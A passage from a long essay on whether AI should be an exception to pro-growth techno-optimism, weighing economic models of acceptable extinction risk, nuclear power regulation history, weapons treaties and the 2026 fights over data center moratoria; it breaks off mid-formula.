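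In a second model, people face the entire risk at once when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, with and without medical advances that halve the death rate and so raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
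| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones thinks values of γ above 1 are more plausible, and many economists use them. With these values, even infinite wealth can't justify much risk of extinction, which supports an exception for AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses different models and similarly finds that when γ is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

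The prospect of longer lives weakens the case for making AI an exception to techno-optimism. Extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer the way extra consumption does. If γ is 2 and AI would double life expectancy, Hazell's 10% risk would be worth taking. Caring about future generations doesn't necessarily make people more cautious either. When Jones gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present, the largest acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too.

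But Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people could get the same medicines from narrower AI, or from superintelligence after 20 more years of safety research, rushing would gain them only 20 years of those benefits. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while research is still making AI safer. Houlden extended the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, then corrected an error in the code in August 2025 and found that a pause is best under some assumptions.

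Jones also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would disagree, because only extinction ends humanity's future. If they are right, the acceptable risks are lower than those in his table.

### Risk per year and risk per step

Jones's models leave out the dangers people already live with. Nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation in any year, even if nobody invents anything else. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an investment fund, call this "state risk". It comes from being at a certain level of technology and builds up the longer people stay there. "Transition risk" comes from taking a new step, such as running a dangerous experiment or switching on a new kind of AI.

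Suppose existing technologies carry a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and that at the present pace of progress people need 200 years to build defences that remove this danger. Civilisation's chance of surviving is then 0.999²⁰⁰, or 81.9%. If the pace of progress doubles, the danger lasts only 100 years and the chance rises to 90.5%.

Now suppose they must also develop advanced AI, which carries a one-time 10% risk. This multiplies both chances by 0.9, reducing them to 73.7% and 81.4%. Speed still helps, because the AI risk is the same on either path. But if doubling the pace also makes people rush AI and raises its risk to 20%, the chance on the faster path falls to 72.4%, slightly below the slower path's 73.7%.

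| Pace of progress | Years in danger | Risk of the AI step | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 200 | None | 81.9% |
| Double | 100 | None | 90.5% |
| Present | 200 | 10% | 73.7% |
| Double | 100 | 10% | 81.4% |
| Double, with AI rushed | 100 | 20% | 72.4% |
| Double, with extra care over AI | 100 | 5% | 86.0% |

The formal case for growth with an exception for AI is that people should move quickly through a danger that recurs every year but take care over one that comes from a single step. The best path that includes AI is to speed up everything else and make AI safer.

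The case is weaker if people need AI to build the defences, because delaying AI would then prolong the yearly danger. If that danger were 0.1%, waiting to cut the AI risk from 10% to 5% would be worthwhile only if it took less than about 54 years. If the danger were 1%, the limit would be about five years. So an advocate who thinks pandemics or nuclear war could soon end civilisation has a reason to keep any pause in AI short, unless people can build the defences without AI.

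In this example, doubling the pace improves the chance of survival even if haste raises the AI risk, as long as that risk stays below about 18.6%. Nobody knows how much haste would raise it, and the argument for making AI an exception depends heavily on how large that increase is.

### Whether wealth buys safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) generalize the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They add up the yearly risks over the whole future and call the total X. The chance that humanity never destroys itself is e⁻ˣ, where e is about 2.718. In the example without AI, X is 0.1% × 200, or 0.2, so the chance of survival is again 81.9%.

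Humanity can last only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep X, the sum of the yearly risks, finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain eventually, and faster progress can't make it more likely. If the risk does fall fast enough, faster progress lowers X by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. Stopping all progress would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe certain if it never ends. In one of the paper's examples, civilisation has a 65% chance of survival and faces a yearly risk of 0.1%, rising with technology. Jumping ten years ahead would raise its chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

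They also give a reason to expect the yearly risk to fall. People can give up some consumption for safety, by banning dangerous ways of producing things or by paying to detect pandemics, and they become more willing to do so as they get richer. If doubling technology doubles the risk, but giving up half of consumption cuts the risk to a quarter, then a society that doubled its technology could give up 30% of its possible consumption and end up 40% richer with slightly less risk. Societies accept danger in return for growth when they are poor and spend more of their growth on safety as they get richer, so the risk rises and then falls, as pollution has in some countries. For this to give humanity a chance of lasting, γ usually has to be above 1, as in the versions of Jones's model that favor caution about AI.

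This supports the growth that safety advocates want outside AI. It also weakens any argument that people should stop developing technology altogether because it has brought new dangers. But the main result assumes that everything speeds up together, including protective policies and tools. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while these protections develop no faster than before, and the chance of survival falls to zero. An advocate could say that AI fits this example if companies improve their models faster than legislatures write laws and researchers learn to control the models.

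Faster progress also has a less certain effect on transition risk. If each experiment is equally dangerous whether or not others run at the same time, running them all sooner doesn't change the total risk. If running them together makes each one more dangerous, speed can increase the total. A good policy response may reverse this effect when one safety measure covers many experiments. For example, testing wastewater for viruses protects people from every laboratory in the area, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Much AI safety work is probably more like the equipment, since someone has to test each new model.

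The part of the argument about wealth assumes that governments will respond well. In 2019 a commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's first version of the argument, objected that rivals, however rich, may develop dangerous technology for fear of losing to each other. The objection is serious for AI, because some of the world's richest companies and countries are racing to build it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and they cite work arguing that present policy is far from optimal.

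They say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They conclude that even people who care only about existential risk should often welcome new technology, and should support well-targeted safety measures that do little harm to progress in general. This position is close to the narrow exception, although they don't say what such measures would be for AI.

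2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business website, draws a simpler lesson from the newest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper (2025), namely that risk "is outrun" and that caution belongs in steering, not in braking. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually positive and may be high. But according to a passage that 2PM itself quotes, growth beyond a certain rate increases the total risk when faster experimentation makes each step more dangerous. The safest rate is still above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger, so permanent stagnation is not the safest course, but slowing one dangerous technology could be.

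### When progress brings the end closer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress usually makes people safer or leaves the risk unchanged. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers the possibility that faster progress also brings humanity's end closer. He asks whether it would be good to advance all progress, including science, the economy and moral attitudes, by one year, and finds that the answer depends on what eventually ends humanity.

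Suppose humanity has ten years left, and life keeps improving, so that the first year is worth 10, the next 11, and so on up to 19. Moving progress forward by a year means skipping the year worth 10. If an asteroid will end everything on a fixed date, humanity gains a final year worth 20 in exchange, a net gain of 10. But if humanity will destroy itself as soon as it discovers a certain weapon, faster progress brings that discovery a year earlier, and humanity just loses the year worth 10. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

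Bostrom's ten extra years also depend on a fixed end date. If faster progress makes the end come ten years earlier, humanity gains no extra time, and speeding up isn't worth even a 0.001% risk.

Ord calls himself a natural optimist and an advocate for progress, and he doesn't claim that progress is bad. He argues that its excellent record can't settle whether it is good overall, because the record doesn't show whether progress has also brought humanity's end nearer. He finds either possibility plausible. He also allows that progress may be better than stagnation, in which case people may still need to protect it.

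Ord's argument supports restricting AI if AI is the discovery most likely to end humanity. Delaying AI alone by a year would then give people another year of life and still let them enjoy progress in everything else. But the argument could also undermine safety advocates' optimism about other technology, since ordinary science and economic growth led to nuclear weapons and climate change. Ord says that if speeding up all progress turns out to be harmful on balance, people might do better to speed up moral and institutional progress and perhaps delay science, technology and growth. Someone who accepted this would need a reason to think nuclear power and clinical trials are among the safe kinds of progress.

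One reply is that Ord's unlucky civilisation cannot escape its weapon, whereas better technology and greater wealth eventually make Trammell and Aschenbrenner's civilisation safe. If people can build lasting defences, progress may bring safety closer as well as danger. Ord would welcome an argument that progress lengthens humanity's future, but he says supporters of progress can't just assume that it does. He points out that natural disasters pose little risk of extinction, so progress can't reduce that risk by much, and it seems to have added larger risks of its own.

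### Science and engineered pandemics

Outside AI, the main risk that might make faster science a mistake is probably an engineered virus. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, an economist who later led Open Philanthropy's growth fund, tried to weigh the benefits of faster science against this risk. He left out the dangers of AI, partly because companies drive AI progress and he was studying ways to speed up academic science. His paper is therefore a good test of whether people should speed up science other than AI.

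Clancy starts with a parent whose child will be born just as small groups become able to make terrible new viruses. The parent can't prevent this but could delay it for a year by pausing science. If science continues, the child spends one more year in danger. Let d be the chance of dying from such a virus in a year. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The benefit goes to the grandchild, whose life is better by a proportion x because of higher income and y because of longer life. Science is worth continuing if 2d is less than x + y, so the break-even risk is

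d* = (x + y) / 2

Clancy estimates x at 0.125% and y at 0.261%, which makes d* about 0.2%. In the more detailed model he prefers, it is 0.12%.

Clancy compares this break-even risk with forecasts from a tournament on threats to humanity. The forecasters included biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, who debated one another before giving final answers. He calculates that the superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of death of 0.0021% a year, and the experts' answers 0.0385%. The experts' figure is equivalent to another Covid-19 about every two and a half years, but is only a third of the break-even risk. Speeding up science is therefore worthwhile on either forecast, provided the calculation excludes the chance that civilisation ends.

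Including that chance can reverse the result. The experts' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is about 140 times the superforecasters'. On the experts' figures, in one version of Clancy's model, people shouldn't speed up science if they value the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, that threshold would be much higher. If it rises in proportion, it is at least 14,000 years, still far less than the million years in the example based on Bostrom. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimate.

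Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team considers the tournament's forecasts far too low. Berger and Oehlsen call this view unusually plausible, because of the team's expertise and evidence that has become public since the tournament, but they don't give the team's own figure. The result for deaths short of extinction would reverse if the real risk were about three times the experts' estimate, or nearly 60 times the superforecasters'. Someone who cares a great deal about the distant future could oppose faster progress in biology even if the forecasts are right.

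Clancy's work therefore gives people who care mostly about the next few generations a reason to support faster science. It gives longtermists, including those who fund AI safety, less reason to do so. They can support cheaper housing and nuclear power without worrying much about engineered viruses, but they have to be selective about which biology research they support.

Advanced AI could also change whether faster progress in biology is worth the risk. Clancy describes a future in which AI provides defences against engineered viruses. A safety advocate who expects such defences within 20 years would have a reason not to hurry the most dangerous biological research in the meantime.

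AI might also make the danger arrive sooner. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the laboratory work, not of getting materials. If AI models can guide people through that work, the risk will depend less on how fast academic biology advances and more on what the models help people do. Slowing biology in general would then delay cures without making the models less useful to terrorists.

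## Whether politics can hold a narrow exception

Someone can accept that frontier AI is a special case and still oppose the campaign to limit it, because politicians might fail both to write the exception into law and to keep it narrow. The campaign could strengthen people who want to stop other technologies, and the resulting laws could burden ordinary uses of AI but fail to restrict the dangerous ones.

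### One dial for everything

Zvi Mowshowitz gives the fullest version of this objection in *The Dial of Progress* (2023), though he only half believes it. He was trying to explain why Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen, whom he considers highly intelligent and well-meaning, had published what he thought were bizarrely poor arguments about AI risk. His theory was that they believed public debate was too crude for good arguments.

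On this theory, society in effect has a single dial for progress. Turning it up lets people build homes, generate power and develop drugs with fewer permissions, and turning it down makes all of these harder. The theory also assumes that progress is easy to stop. Jason Crawford told Clara Collier in Asterisk that most of history's inventive periods soon died out, whereas effective altruists tend to see progress as almost unstoppable. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey similarly argues on Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable* that progress can reverse when entrenched institutions block new ideas.

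The remaining premise is that the public cannot take in a qualified message, so when advocates say "build everything except this", voters and officials hear "build less". On this view, the resulting AI rules protect established companies and restrict everyday uses without preventing a catastrophe, and the public mood against building makes it harder to build anything else. Anyone who believes this should praise progress in public, even with weak arguments, and discuss extinction quietly with the few people who can do something about it.

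Rules for one field can affect another. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* argues that energy permits and copyright law now obstruct AI, though legislators wrote most of those rules for other purposes. But the dial theory requires the effect to spread from AI to other fields. A law about very large training runs has no obvious way to delay an apartment building. Any harm it did there would have to come from changing what people think of technology.

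Mowshowitz's main example is Covid-19. He thinks the best policy would have been to weigh each measure's effect on infections against its drawbacks. Instead, one camp nearly always wanted more restrictions and the other fewer. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups deliberately infect themselves and then isolate. Cowen thought this would in practice amount to the weak lockdown in the Netherlands. When Hanson protested, Cowen replied that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent".

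Yet people did draw some distinctions. Mowshowitz notes that advice on masks, surfaces and outdoor meetings gradually improved because some people kept defending the sensible version of each rule. One of his readers points out that Donald Trump's support for vaccination never fitted either camp.

Mowshowitz concludes that the dial "somewhat exists". If he controlled it, he would turn it up about as far as it goes, even though this would speed up AI, which he thinks might kill everyone. He reasons that people in a prosperous society would be less desperate and make better decisions, including about AI. He would much rather have separate dials for AI capabilities and everything else. He suspects that some optimists cling to AI because they are losing everywhere else, and that they would accept more caution about AI if they could build houses and power plants.

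Some recent laws suggest that politicians can restrict AI while loosening rules on other technology and building. In the autumn of 2025 Governor Newsom signed Scott Wiener's AI safety law and, less than two weeks later, his law allowing taller apartment buildings. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up the licensing of nuclear reactors while several states were considering limits on AI. California's AI law is mild, though, and may not frighten anyone into opposing other technology. Nobody has yet tried the severe limits that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

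### What Cowen and Andreessen wrote

Neither man put forward the dial theory in the pieces that prompted Mowshowitz's essay. Cowen's column, *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, responds to a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI executives and researchers, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cowen says he doesn't think the current path of AI poses that risk, but he spends most of the column on tactics. He asks why no community bankers or car dealers signed, and why anyone would tie their cause to pandemics, which he calls "a political stinker".

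Contrary to what the dial theory implies, his main prediction is that talk of extinction will speed AI up. He expects it to put AI in the hands of national security officials, who will want the United States to stay ahead of its rivals.

Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, from earlier that year, comes closer to the theory. He argues that nobody can foresee the effects of so large a change, so no particular story of doom deserves much weight. He would go ahead because he expects upheaval with or without AI. But he also asks what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence, and whether such a society might perish anyway. He seems to treat fear of AI as a symptom of a general loss of confidence, which is roughly what the dial measures. Still, he supports AI safety research and has funded some of it. In a podcast announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued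 that people who worry about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state, a view that doesn't depend on the dial.

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023, has a political purpose. On a podcast quoted by Shin (2023) in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. But his case against extinction is about AI itself. He argues that a machine has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. The claim about goals was easier to make before companies began selling AI agents that pursue tasks by themselves for hours, whether or not they "want" anything.

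Andreessen's political argument is about who benefits from reform. He borrows the economists' story of "Baptists and Bootleggers" from Prohibition, when sincere campaigners against alcohol gave cover to criminals who profited from the ban. He believes the Bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. He cites the banking reforms of 2010, which politicians sold as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks grew much larger afterward. He also calls the slippery slope "an inevitability", though there he is writing about rules on speech. In his experience with social media, any system for removing the worst content attracts demands to remove more.

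Andreessen fears that AI rules will grow and that large companies will capture them, but he does not say that the rules will stop anyone building houses. Several of Mowshowitz's readers doubted his account of the two men's motives, and one suspected ordinary motivated reasoning. Another observed that Cowen writes with more nuance about immigration. Mowshowitz answered that the theory permits some nuance, since going too far can cause a backlash. The theory is therefore hard to refute as an account of Cowen, because it fits him whether he is blunt or subtle, though it could still be right about politics.

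### The trade Mowshowitz offered

Mowshowitz reasoned that if Cowen and Andreessen do think this way, they and the safety advocates want many of the same things and could make a deal. Advocates would campaign harder for housing, transport, energy, immigration, medicine and the everyday benefits of AI. In return, believers in the dial would put more of their own effort into those causes, stop making bad arguments against extinction risk and, if the subject tired them, politely decline to discuss it. He also suggested other exchanges, such as more private work with companies and officials, where both sides think nuance is possible.

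Many advocates already promote growth outside AI, as the offer would require, though probably not because of it. Mowshowitz works unpaid on shipping law, and Coefficient Giving set up its $120 million growth fund two years after his essay. This weakens their bargaining position, because someone who already wants cheaper housing gives up nothing by campaigning for it, and the other side has no reason to offer anything in return. Alex Bores, for example, supports new housing, but a group that Andreessen's firm helped to fund still ran attack ads against him.

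Energy is different because cheap electricity helps the AI companies that safety advocates want to slow down. Campaigning for faster power permits is therefore a concession, which makes it more valuable in a trade but also more dangerous to give before getting anything in return. Neither movement has anyone who can make a binding agreement on its behalf, and AI companies could take the power and keep fighting limits on AI.

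### What stopped nuclear power

Both sides cite nuclear power as a warning. In the simplest account, from *The Enemies of Progress*, campaigners used apocalyptic rhetoric to win the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the commission then banned new plants for 50 years.

The commission never imposed such a ban. It approved no new construction of power reactors between 1978 and 2012, but utilities finished more than 40 that they had already begun. Since 2012 it has also licensed several reactors that their owners decided not to build. Orders had already collapsed when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they later cancelled every order they had placed from 1975 to 1978.

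Part of the reason was that utilities needed fewer plants than they had expected. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. High interest rates also hurt reactors more than other power stations, because their owners borrow billions and wait years before selling any electricity.

The 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 also cost, on average, about three times their original estimates, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Even those begun in 1966 and 1967, under much lighter rules, cost about double. Stricter rules raised costs further, particularly when officials changed them during construction and engineers had to redo finished work. A fire at an Alabama plant in 1975 led to one set of changes, and Three Mile Island led to many more. The effects of regulation and interest rates are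 hard to separate, because each month of delay cost more when borrowing was expensive.

Regulators had much less to do with the problems at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Its two newest reactors won approval in 2012 and opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost around $35 billion in total, more than twice the estimate. The builders started before they had finished the detailed design, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction. France, by contrast, built more than 50 reactors in about two decades, and South Korea cut its costs by repeating similar designs. Both countries regulate reactors, so safety rules alone need not stop construction.

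Opponents could also use those rules to close a plant, however. On Long Island, a utility spent almost $6 billion on the Shoreham plant. After Three Mile Island, every plant needed an emergency plan for evacuating the surrounding area. That rule sounds reasonable, but local politicians used it to close Shoreham after it was built. The county and the state refused to take part in a plan. The federal commission licensed the plant for full power in 1989, but by then the utility had agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar so that the state could dismantle it.

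Regulation probably did much of the damage to nuclear power, but not all of it. An advocate or accelerationist who says that fear alone killed the industry leaves out interest rates, weak demand and the builders' own mistakes.

### Two readings, and two kinds of agency

Yudkowsky and Soares, Berger and Oehlsen, and Andrew Ng all think people feared nuclear power too much. If excessive rules killed a good technology, a campaigner who wants officials to license AI systems seems to be asking them to repeat the mistake.

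But accidents also did much to turn people against reactors, and some were preventable. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at a reactor in Ohio, where the operators caught the problem in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. In Japan, the owner of the Fukushima plant calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike, but it did not raise its defences, and a tsunami flooded the plant in 2011. In response, Germany sped up the closure of its own reactors, and it shut the last in 2023. On this reading, the industry would have been better off with stricter enforcement of the few rules that mattered.

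The two readings are compatible, because a regulator can demand too much paperwork and still miss a faulty valve. The second reading gives AI companies a reason to want some regulation early, because a disaster could bring much harsher laws than any Wiener or Bores has proposed.

The readings leave the tension in the advocates' position unresolved, since some advocates want AI agencies modelled on nuclear ones. A safety advocate quoted in *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies* objects to confident claims that global limits on computing power, or a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), are infeasible. The advocate argues that nobody can predict what governments will agree to, because they have so little experience with technologies that could end humanity.

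The IAEA does a different job from the American commission. Since 1957 it has promoted nuclear power while inspecting civilian sites to check that nobody diverts material to bombs. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, though much of this is due to treaties and alliances. An advocate can consistently believe that governments over-regulated reactors and that inspectors should watch the largest AI training runs, because a superintelligence, unlike a reactor, might endanger the whole species.

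A licensing agency that must approve each new AI system is harder to defend. The public blames officials for an accident they allowed, but almost never for a useful product they delayed, so officials have a reason to keep asking for more evidence. That incentive would remain even if the agency's founders wanted a narrow rule. Clara Collier conceded to Crawford that reasonable fear of nuclear weapons helped cause the over-regulation of reactors, which is probably the best evidence that fear of one technology tends to spread to the regulation of others.

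### Crawford's solutionism

In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, on his site The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford warns that a new agency demanding proof of safety could leave AI "like nuclear, where nothing gets approved". He calls safety "a favorite weapon of anyone who opposes any new technology". In Britain in the 1820s, before any passenger locomotive ran, one commentator hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour.

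Yet Crawford draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the one Mowshowitz attributes to Cowen and Andreessen. He wants supporters of progress to acknowledge the risks of AI openly, help find them and work on solving them, an approach he calls solutionism. He regards safety as one of the achievements of progress. Early cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation. People used to make technologies safe only after somebody had died, and Crawford thinks they are right to do more of that work in advance now.

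He also thinks denying the risks of AI is bad politics. The public already worries about AI, so technologists who dismiss the risks will lose credibility and others will write the rules. If nobody offers a plan that lets development continue, politicians will adopt one that stops it. He favors a model like the American government's approach to self-driving cars, which companies have introduced cautiously and gradually.

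This is good advice for risks that people can discover gradually, as they can with self-driving cars. But it doesn't obviously help with the unrecoverable failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, if the system is ready before the solution. Crawford wants to identify risks in order to make technology safer, "not in order to slow or stop progress". Yet slowing down sometimes gives engineers time to solve the problem. A solutionist could accept a pause for that reason, as Crawford does when he says a short moratorium on one line of research can make sense.

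Mowshowitz was willing to compromise. He listed Crawford's plea among his possible trades and cited Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that companies put about as much effort into preventing a catastrophe as into making AI more capable. That would be a large change, but it would not require anyone to stop developing AI.

### Bans on particular weapons

Governments have kept some exceptions narrow for decades. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons, and a 1993 treaty bans chemical ones. By July 2023 the countries in the second treaty had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, and the chemical industry had kept operating. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before armies had used them widely, and surgeons continued to use lasers to correct eyesight.

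Hardly anyone considers these treaties an attack on chemistry, biology or optics. One of Mowshowitz's readers says this is because most people want governments to regulate superweapons but don't think of them as "progress". If that is right, the dial applies only to things people already count as progress, and advocates might do best to present superintelligence as a weapon. Their opponents would reply that the same systems write software and help to discover drugs, and that consumers pay to use them, which was never true of nerve gas.

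Governments have also violated these bans. The Soviet Union signed the treaty on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and attacked a town with sarin in 2017. The world could survive these violations, but it might not survive a single violation of a ban on superintelligence. Advocates therefore need a ban that is as narrow as these treaties but much better enforced, and better enforcement gives officials more reason to intrude.

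Andreessen agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but says a ban would fail because AI is "math and code", the easiest material in the world to obtain, unlike plutonium. Cowen recommended this passage in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023). Andreessen's argument works well for models that anyone can download, but is weaker for training new frontier systems, which requires scarce chips.

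Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the safety movement, argues in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (2026) that the movement's philosophical thought experiments have become proposals for the mass surveillance of researchers. She begins with a case from that October in which security experts used AI to find two critical flaws that humans had missed in PHP, the code behind about two-thirds of the web. Surveillance of researchers could hinder work like this. Counting chips would intrude on fewer people, but if laptops catch up, as Buterin expects, the pressure to watch people would grow.

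### Whether over-regulation costs less

Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers' forecasts, thinks people spend too much time worrying about such mistakes. Grace (2026) begins *Live disagreements with people around me* by claiming that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than not stopping AI too much. She calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. She isn't very troubled by badly designed rules either, because they will often slow AI by accident. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on her earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she gives a similar answer to people who think officials are too ignorant to regulate AI, which is that officials don't need discernment to obstruct it.

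The first claim, Grace's, easily passes a test based on nuclear power. Suppose Ng is right that holding back reactors caused millions of early deaths from air pollution, say five million, or about 0.06% of the people now alive. Over-regulating AI could do as much harm and still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points, even ignoring future generations.

But AI might do far more good than reactors. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could halve the death rate, as in one of Charles Jones's models, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4% of everyone alive. To be worthwhile, a two-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points, and a delay as long as the 34-year gap in American reactor approvals would have to reduce it by more than 12 points. Yudkowsky and Soares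 would accept the longer delay, but someone who puts the whole risk at 10% could not, unless they counted future generations.

The harm from over-regulation depends on how long the rules last. It is small if people correct them within a few years, but nuclear power shows that correction may take decades. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* warns that a long delay could also prolong other dangers, though a reader replies there that only the protection AI adds beyond what other defences provide should count.

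Some people reject the whole comparison because it counts only survival. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted a Stratechery newsletter whose author found the idea of a global regime to regulate intelligence so repellent that he would "rather roll the dice". The author added that living freely also counts for a lot. Reece wasn't sure he agreed. Someone may reasonably accept a little more danger to avoid a surveillance state, but this gamble also risks everyone else's life, and many of those people would rather have the regulation.

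Grace's point about badly designed rules is harder to reconcile with the nuclear record. The rules that slowed nuclear power did nothing to limit warheads. While American utilities were cancelling reactors, the world's stock of warheads kept growing, to about 70,000 in 1986. AI rules could similarly keep chatbots out of hospitals while companies and armies train stronger systems in private. The parallel is imperfect because governments paid for the warheads, whereas AI companies rely on customers and investors to pay for training. A clumsy rule that cost them enough revenue would slow frontier AI too, unless a government paid for the training instead.

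## The 2026 fight over data centers

In 2026, AI safety advocates had a chance to back data center moratoriums, a clumsy kind of rule that might slow frontier AI. Officials and voters impose these moratoriums through permits, hearings and local ballots. Homeowners use the same tools to block apartment buildings, and supporters of the abundance agenda want to weaken those tools. Advocates who want to slow AI but build nearly everything else had to decide which goal mattered more to them here. Their choices are better evidence of their priorities than their statements about nuclear power, though only a few have explained their reasons at length.

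### Moratoria and ballot measures

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on AI data centers. In the press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause" in AI development. Sanders's draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, about a fiftieth of what a large nuclear reactor produces, if they have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI computing.

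Under the bill, nobody could build or upgrade such a site until Congress passed laws requiring the government to review AI products before release and make sure they did not threaten "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share the companies' wealth with the public, and stop data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. In the meantime, the United States would stop exporting AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

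One of the conditions would outlast the moratorium, giving communities the power to approve or reject any data center that affected them. A supporter of the abundance agenda might accept a temporary halt as an emergency measure but object to a permanent local veto.

The bill had almost no chance of passing, and most of the fight took place in towns and states. According to Brookings, at least 15 states considered pauses and 100 localities approved them. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it in April, according to the Rockefeller Institute. In May, more than 350 people came to a meeting in Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York, to oppose a data center planned for a 120-acre site. The town board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium. In Perth, another New York town, the supervisor defended a one-year moratorium partly as a way to keep local control,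 an argument also commonly made against new apartments.

In July New York became the first state with a data center moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order stops the state for up to a year from issuing environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, as Sataua reported in *‘New York will lead the way’* (2026). Projects that already have permits can go ahead. The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Hochul had not signed the bill by October, when New York City's mayor promised to press her to sign it, as Yildirim reported in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

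In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, and the industry won only one. Candidates from both parties also benefited from opposing construction. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) cites Texas, where a Democrat who campaigned for an immediate moratorium unseated the Republican governor, and New Hampshire, where the Republican governor called for a moratorium and won re-election.

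### What the voters were angry about

David Krueger researches AI at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI. He believes voters want to pause AI itself. He cites polls in which Americans of all political leanings favor a pause, and one in which 70% of Democrats want American companies to stop on their own until Congress acts.

Andy Masley, a blogger and effective altruist who is very worried about advanced AI, thinks most of the anger is about data centers. He cites a poll that let people explain in their own words why they opposed data centers, and very few gave a reason related to AI safety.

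Both could be right about the polls. The same person can tell one pollster that AI companies should pause and another that she opposes a data center because of her electricity bill. The ballot measures can't show which reason matters more to her, because they covered only data centers. Pollsters would learn more by asking people who oppose a local data center whether they would still object if it used no water and lowered their bills, or whether they would give up the AI services they use in return for a pause.

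If Krueger is right, these voters already want what safety advocates want and only need a better policy. If Masley is right, many of them will lose interest once companies pay for their own power and find another source of water.

### How much a ban would slow AI

Masley has spent much of the past two years correcting exaggerated claims about the water and electricity that AI uses. People often ask him why he doesn't let the claims pass, since they might help to slow AI. One of his answers is that local bans will hardly slow it. Data centers have a huge amount of money behind them, America has plenty of empty land, and when one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it.

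He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley doesn't give the calculation, but a rough formula shows what the estimate requires:

delay = s × D

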